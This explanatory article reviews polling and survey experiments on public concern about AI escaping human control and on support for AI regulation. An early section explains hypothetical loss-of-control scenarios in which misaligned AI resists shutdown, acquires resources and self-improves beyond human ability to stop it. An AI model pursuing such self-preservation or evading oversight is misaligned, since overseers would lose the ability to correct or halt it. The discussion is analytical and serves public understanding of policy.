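# Public perceptions of loss-of-control risk from advanced AI, and how briefings change support for regulation

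## Loss of control, immediate harms and what a briefing does

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener voiced this fear early in the history of computing, but it gained prominence after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Pollsters now regularly ask the public about it, and find widespread worry and majority support for regulating AI. Some researchers give people a briefing before they answer, such as a text, a few headlines, a talk or an information pack, to see whether hearing about long-term dangers, or about harms AI already causes, changes how large they think the risk is and which rules they would support.

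### How AI could escape control

Experts define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they could later regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks cases by severity, from deviations that are fairly easy to contain, through great damage that people can still halt at high cost, to permanent outcomes such as extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin,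 Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is broader still, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field). A poll question about AI "getting out of control" may therefore mean extinction to one respondent and a misbehaving chatbot to another.

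The argument that it could happen is short. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give it four steps:

1. People will build AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. Nobody will work out how to give these agents goals compatible with human welfare.
3. Developers will build or select the agents for competence, which will bring them the power to achieve their goals.
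4. AI will therefore control most of the future, in ways that are bad for people in the long run.

Step 2 needs the most explanation because developers choose what they train a system to do. But nobody can write down everything they want. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Training can also go wrong when the intended goal is fine. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that nobody chose. A system is "misaligned" when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended.

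People might notice that an advanced AI system is dangerous and still be unable to switch it off. The usual argument is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the final goal unchanged, help with almost any final goal. A system with nearly any aim would then have a reason to resist shutdown, even without malice. If it could also improve its own intelligence, with each improvement making the next easier, it might become so much better than people at planning and persuasion that no attempt to stop it would work.

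Many people reject at least one step in the argument for loss-of-control risk. Grace and Young list some objections themselves: it is unclear that AI will tend to have goals that are bad for people, competence is only one form of power, and the same reasoning seems to apply to companies, which are more capable than any individual and have not taken over the world. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the access to do harm. Some experts doubt that AI will ever have the capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

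Loss of control can also happen without an AI resisting anyone. The House of Lords Library, which prepares background notes for members of Britain's upper house, describes a "passive" loss of control in which people stop supervising AI because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee.

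Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person with a harmful purpose uses AI as a tool, and the AI does what that person wants. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In the typical loss-of-control scenario, the system does something nobody wanted, and keeping criminals away from it would not help. The two can overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct an AI to escape oversight, and either could end in catastrophe. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, covers the worst outcomes of both. Much of what Stix and colleagues count as loss of control is far less severe.

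### Immediate harms and preventive rules

Immediate harms are those that AI causes now or is close to causing, such as lost jobs, bias, misinformation and harm to children. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, name biased decisions and deepfake pornography among them. People disagree about these harms too. Bengio and colleagues, for example, found several studies in which employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and others, from the United States and Denmark, that showed no relationship between AI and overall employment. Both sides of that argument can use employment data, but there are no past losses of control over a superintelligence to study, so a briefing about that danger has to persuade by reasoning, analogy or the standing of the experts who fear it.

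Preventive regulation means rules intended to avert a disaster, such as mandatory safety tests, licences, a pause or a ban. In British proposals collected by the House of Lords Library, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, calls for compulsory testing before a general-purpose AI system is available to the public, and the campaign group ControlAI calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 already requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The EU code also covers loss of control, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is a voluntary aid to complying with the EU's AI Act.

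Support for some of these measures reveals more about a person's fears than support for others. Someone who backs safety testing may be worried about biased models or uncontrollable ones, because a test could catch either. A ban on superintelligence would do little about biased hiring software, so support for a ban is less likely to come from worry about bias.

### The dispute over the extinction statement

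In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, criticized the direction of the discussion, warning against science fiction "dressed up as science" and asking for attention to today's problems.

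The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* two weeks later, on 30 May. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, but its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people already feel.

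Critics still saw a choice between priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. In late June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared the talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought it served technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

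The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*'s editors in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because a missed one can kill. For AI, Price takes as a rough standard the risk in commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and regards even that as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. Grace and Young report that the median member of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters frequently gives human extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of 0.4% to 5%. The lower figure is 40,000 times Price's limit. They concede that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. This would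 not much trouble Price, who places the burden of proof on whoever wants to set the danger aside and thinks *Nature*'s editors had not come close to meeting it.

This is a strong reply to the charge that extinction is too speculative to discuss, but it doesn't address the charge that discussing it disadvantages people whom AI is harming now. On that charge, Price argues that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that choices made today constrain what is possible later, so a community that worked on only one kind would make itself less effective. Price may be right about where attention should go, but the editors' claim was about where it actually goes.

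Hoes and Gilardi call the survey-testable form of the claim the "distraction hypothesis": talk of existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms. They trace its roots to a 2016 warning that misguided fears about AI could divert resources in unproductive directions. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) explains that the distraction would work because a biased algorithm or a breach of privacy looks trivial next to the annihilation of humanity. One can just as easily imagine a frightening story about future AI making people more suspicious of the AI they already use. Later experiments have tested both possibilities.

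The critics' argument covers more than public concern. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the wider argument, in which talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and draws companies and lawmakers towards future problems. They find it largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which suggests that he had not been distracted from present harms. (One of the paper's writers works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter.) A survey cannot settle this wider dispute, because a parliament might neglect bias even if its voters were as worried about it as before.

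### What a briefing can change

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out. Headlines about extinction and headlines about biased hiring are both about AI, but they emphasize different dangers. Either kind could affect people's later answers to a researcher in several ways.

A briefing may change people's opinions by teaching them something new, such as that an AI system might resist shutdown, or by reminding them of what they already knew and so changing how much weight they give it. *News framing and public opinion* (2012), an experiment with 1,537 participants, found that news frames had both effects, with changes in the content of beliefs more prominent than changes in their importance. Emotions may also matter. *Dealing with feelings* (2013), a smaller experiment with 161 people, examined positive and negative emotions as another link between a news frame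 and an opinion. Fear of extinction and anger about a deepfake could well lead people to support different rules.

The remaining possibility is that respondents are trying to please the researcher. Someone who has just read a page on how AI might escape control, and is then asked how dangerous AI is, can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and some people will give it. Researchers can't distinguish these answers from real changes of opinion unless they disguise the purpose of the study or ask again some weeks later.

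Researchers test whether a briefing has any effect by running a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different material and compare the answers. In an invented example, a researcher recruits 2,000 adults and assigns each to one of two groups by coin toss. About half read a page arguing that AI could escape human control. The rest are the control group, which gets either no briefing or an irrelevant one. Here, they read a page on the history of the bicycle. Everyone then answers the same questions, and 40% of those who read about AI call loss of control likely, compared with 30% of the control group.

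The study assigned the reading at random, so the groups should be alike, on average, in age, politics and prior fear of AI. Both groups also had the same news that week. The ten-point gap is therefore an estimate of the page's effect, with a 95% margin of error of about four points for groups of this size. If people had chosen their own reading, those already worried might have chosen the page on AI, and the same gap could have appeared without the page changing anyone's mind. To test the distraction hypothesis with the same design, a researcher can add a question about bias or lost jobs and check whether those who read about loss of control worry less about that harm than the control group does.

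Suppose the researcher also asks about a law requiring safety tests, and 71% of the readers support it, compared with 70% of the control group. With a margin of error of four points, that result is consistent with anything from a three-point drop in support to a five-point rise. The page clearly raised the perceived risk, but the researcher can't tell whether it changed support for the law.

People can come to fear AI more without becoming more supportive of a law requiring safety tests. They may think that the tests would not work, that the government would botch them, or that foreign rivals would ignore them. Many of the newly worried may also have supported the law already because of deepfakes or jobs. If one in five of the newly worried switches to supporting the law and nobody else changes their view, a ten-point rise in worry produces a two-point rise in support. A study would need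 roughly 8,000 people in each group, instead of 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Support can also change while perceived risk stays the same, as when a reader is surprised to learn that no law currently requires safety tests and wants one. Researchers interested in support for regulation therefore have to ask about it directly.

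## What polls find about concern and support for regulation

In September and October 2026, amid warnings about rogue AI agents and calls from the heads of AI companies for a slowdown, several organisations polled Americans about AI. They found widespread worry, and those that asked about regulation found majority support for more of it. But the percentages vary widely with the question. In polls from 2025 and 2026, support for halting the development of more powerful AI ranges from 21% to 64%.

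### The polls of autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% includes people who fear misuse. When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

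In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Few poll questions about regulation mention a drawback. This one did, but many respondents would not have seen slower development as a drawback, so the result is weaker evidence of firm support than it seems. When given four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated".

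CBS News' September poll similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News also asked more directly about loss of control and found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important task for the government, and that the parties differed much less on this question. Human control is an easy goal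 to endorse because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular law.

CNN and SSRS polled 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September. *Are You Worried Too?* (Song, 2026) reports that 88% were worried that AI could surpass human intelligence. It also reports that 71% thought the federal government was doing too little to oversee AI's development, a view held by 85% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 63% of Republicans. Song writes that nearly 90% of Americans are anxious about AI's advance, but the 88% figure covers only worry about AI surpassing human intelligence. *AI ANXIETY* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that three-quarters felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth in general.

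Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked about AI regulation in general. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. Respondents were less sure who should regulate it. When asked to pick the three entities they most trusted to do so, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

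These organisations recruited their respondents in different ways. NORC uses a probability-based panel, which means it picks at random whom to invite. YouGov, a commercial pollster whose results appear below, draws on people who volunteered for its panel and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the adult population in age, education, past vote and other characteristics. A printed margin of error accounts for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for the possibility that people who volunteer for online surveys think differently about technology from people who don't.

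### What has changed since 2023

In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and CNN's comparable figure 17 months later was 71%. Because the pollsters and question wording differed, we can't tell from these figures whether opinion changed. The safest evidence of a trend comes from organisations that repeated their own questions.

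YouGov has the most useful series of polls on concern about human extinction from AI. In April 2023, within weeks of the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. YouGov has asked almost the same question several times since, usually of 1,000 to 2,000 people. MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, reported the late 2024 result.

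| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

With samples of about 1,100, each of the later figures could be off by around four points. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both too large to put down to chance, but the first and last figures are practically the same. Three years in which AI became far more capable, and far more familiar, left Americans about as worried about extinction as they were at the start. (This series stops before the warnings of autumn 2026.)

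General unease about AI has grown. Pew Research Center asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". In 2021, when it first asked, 37% were more concerned than excited (Knight, 2026, *Pew survey*). By June 2025 the share was 50%, and a year later Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% in a sample of 3,488 adults. The two-point change over the last year is within the margin of error, but the 15-point change since 2021 is far outside it. In Fox News polls, the share of voters concerned about AI also rose, from 56% in 2023 to 63% and then 66%.

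Much of the recent rise seems to have happened in 2025. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% the following spring. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives similarly rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported. It then levelled off, at 53% in September. Any fear caused by the news about rogue agents that autumn did not make people more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

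There is less evidence on support for regulation. Navigator found that 66% of people want more regulation, up six points from December 2025. If both polls had about 1,000 respondents, which is typical for a national poll, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over four points, so the rise is probably real. It is also modest, because a majority already wanted more regulation. The share of people who want Washington to prioritise AI rose much faster in Navigator's polling, from 7% to 21%.

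### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's most recent figure of 45% are both presented as the share of people worried that AI could wipe out humanity, and the polls took place within six months of each other. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding these respondents raises YouGov's figure to 55% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which removes almost a third of the gap.

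The rest of the gap could come from the wording or the timing. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten survival, while YouGov asked whether it *will* end the human race, and a person can worry about the first while doubting the second. Warnings about rogue agents were also in the news by the time Quinnipiac asked. Nobody asked similar people both questions in the same week, so the two causes can't be separated.

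The word "AI" seems to matter less than one might expect. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned. Describing a milder outcome matters much more. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, but 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. The latter is close to the "passive" loss of control described earlier, in which people gradually stop supervising AI. So a poll can find that a small minority or a clear majority fears loss of control, depending on how bad an outcome the question describes.

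"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, pointed out in 2023 that someone who ticks "very concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. It ran a poll that April to distinguish these meanings. It recruited 2,444 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to the makeup of the adult population.

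In Rethink Priorities' survey, 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Its respondents also thought extinction less likely than YouGov's did. YouGov set no time limit, and 44% of its respondents called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

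In a second 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the chance that AI causes extinction this century. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that the most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. All three figures accurately summarise the same answers, so campaigners and sceptics could each cite one that supports their view.

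People seem even less concerned about AI when they compare it with other dangers. In the April 2023 poll, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. When researchers in Britain asked adults to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, an estimated 9% listed AI. That figure doesn't show whether the British worry less than Americans do, because a person who wouldn't think of AI unprompted may still be worried when a pollster brings it up.

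In Rethink Priorities' second survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, and 26% disagreed. In a third study, which looked at reasons for disagreeing, 36% of those who disagreed thought that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of the disagreement was therefore about the word "priority", which a person can reject while accepting that AI might kill everyone.

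The clearest attempt to test how wording affects support for a policy concerned the pause letter. In April 2023, YouGov tried three versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development, and found between 58% and 61% in favour and between 19% and 23% against. Rethink Priorities suspected that these versions encouraged people to say yes. One of them mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities changed this to "some" technology leaders and added a short account of why others disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% against.

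Rethink Priorities says its more neutral wording may explain why it found support for a pause seven to ten points lower than YouGov did. But one version of YouGov's question also included a statement of the opposing view, and it still got 60% support. The two organisations used different samples, so the gap might have nothing to do with the wording.

Two other comparisons from the same poll suggest how much results can differ between pollsters. Rethink Priorities found that 70% of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question three months earlier and found 55% in favour. The gap was larger on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents expecting more good, compared with 9% of Monmouth's. Monmouth had described AI as computers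 that can think for themselves, which may well have made people picture something hostile. It had also offered fewer answers, and 46% of its respondents chose equal amounts of good and harm.

The answer choices also explain some of the gap between CNN's and Pew's results. CNN reported that three-quarters of Americans were more fearful than hopeful about AI's growth, while Pew reported that 52% were more concerned than excited about its use in daily life. But Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Only 9% were more excited. Among those who leaned one way, the concerned outnumbered the excited by nearly six to one in Pew's poll, a wider margin than CNN's three to one.

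### Support for rules, a pause and a ban

Almost every pollster finds large majorities in favor of regulating AI when the question is general. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated, 27% somewhat more, and only 4% less. Pollsters have a harder time establishing what people would accept in practice, because a person who says "more regulation" could mean a label on deepfakes or a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

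The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, commissioned the consultancy Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The consultancy contacted them by text message and through survey panels. The institute describes the method in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of those surveyed, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted rules like those for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe was supported by 64%. The same share thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly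 as possible.

In this survey, a pause is only nine points less popular than heavy regulation. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have endorsed both, which makes sense for anyone who sees a pause as one more way to slow AI. Before answering, respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. These amounted to a small briefing, and without a control group nobody can tell whether it changed the answers.

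Support for a ban on more powerful AI drops sharply when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

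The institute asked about data centres in the same way, and support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. It concludes that voters who choose a ban are mostly rejecting unregulated AI. Its results fit that reading well, and they are also consistent with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 30% chose stopping when slowing down was also an option.

| Poll | Support for regulation | Support for a pause, stop or ban |
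|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 70% for an FDA-style agency | 51% for a pause on some AI research |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 73% for slow, heavily regulated development | 64% for an immediate pause |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation | 63% for a temporary ban over no regulation; 21% over mandatory standards |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 86% for independent safety standards | 30% for a stop, from four options |

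Regulation is more popular than a halt in all four polls, but the size of the difference depends mainly on what other options respondents had. For a legislator deciding whether to back a pause, the 21% and 30% figures are better guides to voters' support if the realistic alternative is mandatory testing, while higher figures such as the 64% are better if the alternative is no action.

Two of these four polls come from organisations that want AI regulated, which probably influenced the questions. For example, the AI Policy Institute's standards option mentioned guardrails to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, while its no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. This wording helps explain why respondents favoured standards by 78% to 8%. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and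 that Congress should make sure it is addressed. That statement combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the 84% should not count as an estimate of how many Americans fear loss of control.

The sponsors did not create the majority for regulation. Quinnipiac paid for its own poll, and CNN, the Associated Press and YouGov have no obvious stake in stricter AI laws. Their polls also found majorities that were worried about AI's pace or wanted the government to do more. The AI Policy Institute also published results that are awkward for anyone campaigning for a ban. When it asked people whether they supported or opposed individual proposals, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Even the 59% is a majority, and it may be easier to keep united in Congress than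 the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, because the survey did not specify what the switch would be or who could use it.

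## How people weigh loss of control against immediate harms

People who fear that AI could escape human control may worry more about losing their jobs to it, and even more about grocery prices. Pollsters can compare these worries by asking people to rate each risk separately, choose between risks, or rank AI among all public problems. When people rate risks separately, about as many are concerned about loss of control as about lost jobs. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, more feared people misusing AI than AI acting on its own. When people are asked to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody names AI.

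### Rating each risk alone

The June 2025 survey for the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation is a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. For loss of control, they give only a figure of about 60%, which they attribute to various polls including this one.

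People worry about AI's effect on relationships as much as its effect on jobs, and other polls have similar findings. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which two-thirds of Americans feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions, and 71% feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expect AI to erode people's ability to form meaningful relationships than to improve it. In the Seismic survey, 52% of parents worried about their child befriending an AI, and 69% worried about their child becoming romantically involved with one.

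The Associated Press and NORC found a similar tie in September 2026, when they asked about goals for the government instead of risks. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults thought protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important priority, and about the same share thought so about keeping AI under human control.

Ties like these are partly a product of the method, because respondents can call every risk worrying and every goal important without having to choose between them. The ratings do establish that loss of control isn't a niche worry, which one couldn't have assumed about a danger with no past victims. They are much less useful to a government deciding what to deal with first. Ratings also don't always produce a tie. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated both catastrophic and present risks, and were more worried about the present ones.

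### Choosing between risks

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

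That fairly describes how people rank the two dangers, but a forced choice can't show how far apart they are. Someone who finds misuse slightly more worrying than autonomous AI gives the same answer as someone who thinks autonomous AI is a fantasy. The 52% who chose misuse as the bigger worry and the 73% in the same poll who were concerned about human survival add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of adults must be in both groups.

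The question separates misuse from loss of control, not immediate harms from long-term ones. Misuse includes both a criminal making a deepfake and a terrorist using AI to design a virus, so some of the 52% who chose misuse may have been thinking about the end of civilisation. Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. A politician who saw only the 52% might reasonably concentrate on controlling access. But a third of the public already fears autonomous agents more, and 86% of the same respondents supported independent safety standards, which could cover both risks.

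The Seismic Foundation later had Americans choose between campaign messages, and those about existential risk came last. However, a message can fail for reasons that have little to do with the size of the danger.

### How likely, and how bad

A person's concern about a risk presumably depends on how likely and how bad it seems. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) measured these separately. In October 2023 they recruited 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts, of whom 396 and 118 gave usable answers.

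Each participant saw 18 scenarios in random order, including monopolies, job losses, biased decisions, weaker privacy, terrorist attacks and a war between the United States and China. For each scenario, they used one slider, from 0% to 100%, to rate how likely advanced AI was to cause it "in the next decade or two", and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to rate its possible impact on society.

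The "existential" class had three scenarios: AI overthrows governments and rules in a way most people reject, civilisation collapses, and humanity goes extinct. These are the closest to loss of control, although the extinction question doesn't specify how AI would cause it.

Voters and experts both thought existential risks were much less likely than other risks, such as economic instability or loss of privacy, but much more serious if they happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report these differences as coefficients from a statistical model, −1.489 for likelihood and 0.958 for impact. If the coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for the kind of model they describe, then where another risk was rated 60% likely, an existential risk would be rated about 25% likely. Where the other risk's impact was rated 60 out of 100, the existential risk's would be about 80.

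Overall, voters rated the risks higher than experts did for both likelihood and impact, and they also thought existential risks were more likely. Compared with experts, they were especially worried about the impact of misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, which fits the answers Quinnipiac got three years later.

An invented voter shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose she gives these answers for three of the scenarios:

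| Risk | Likelihood | Impact (0 to 100) | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker privacy | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| Large job losses | 70% | 60 | 42 |
| Human extinction | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The respondent would rank extinction last if a pollster asked which AI harm was most likely, far behind privacy, but first if asked which would be worst. Multiplying likelihood by severity, the standard way to calculate an expected loss, puts job losses first and extinction last again.

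But the last column depends on the impact slider's maximum. The voter can't move it past 100, so her answers imply that the death of everyone is only 1.67 times as bad as large job losses, though she may well think it is a thousand times as bad. She thinks the job losses are seven times as likely as extinction, so extinction tops her list if she considers it more than seven times as bad. This is close to Price's argument about emergency rooms, and it explains how two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger deserves attention.

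Most polls don't ask about likelihood and impact separately, which is partly why "concerned" is ambiguous. It could also be why many people say they are concerned about human survival while giving extinction a low probability.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe their results effectively nullify the debate over near-term and long-term risks, since the public sees something to worry about in every class of risk. They recommend that governments balance their efforts across all classes. The results are consistent with this advice but give it little support. Every scenario, including biased hiring and weaker privacy, was about the next decade or two, so respondents didn't compare a harm that AI causes today with one it might cause later. They also weren't asked which risk should come first. The only policy questions were about the pace of AI development, which voters wanted to slow more than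 experts did, and who should manage the risks. More than half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations over companies or national governments.

The samples are another reason for caution. The researchers recruited voters through a website for survey volunteers and had to weight their answers heavily to resemble the electorate. The weighted answers carried about as much information as those of 140 people picked at random. The expert figures are probably even less reliable. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and fewer than 2% completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or eager to persuade others not to worry.

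### Where AI ranks among public problems

Salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, affects how much public opinion influences policy. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when an issue has low salience, political elites and institutions do more than voters to determine policy. A large majority for regulating AI may therefore put little pressure on a legislator whose constituents care more about other issues.

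In the Seismic survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It still ranked low in October 2026, even after the warnings about rogue agents. When a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That put AI joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the United States.

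Polls that let voters name only one issue understate how much they care about anything other than the economy. In a battleground-state version of the New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% named AI, yet it ranked above crime, guns and racism, all of which American politicians pay attention to. So these polls are good evidence that AI is hardly anyone's top issue, but they don't show where it would rank on a voter's list of five or ten.

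More people name AI as a concern when surveys let them choose several concerns and ask about the years ahead. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey by Public First, a British research firm, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, India, Nigeria and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. That share is about ten times the American figure, but the questions are too different to compare how worried Americans and people elsewhere are about AI.

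None of these polls separates loss of control from other concerns about AI. Someone who names AI as a top problem may be thinking of jobs, children's use of chatbots or electricity bills.

### Whether AI decided votes in the 2026 midterms

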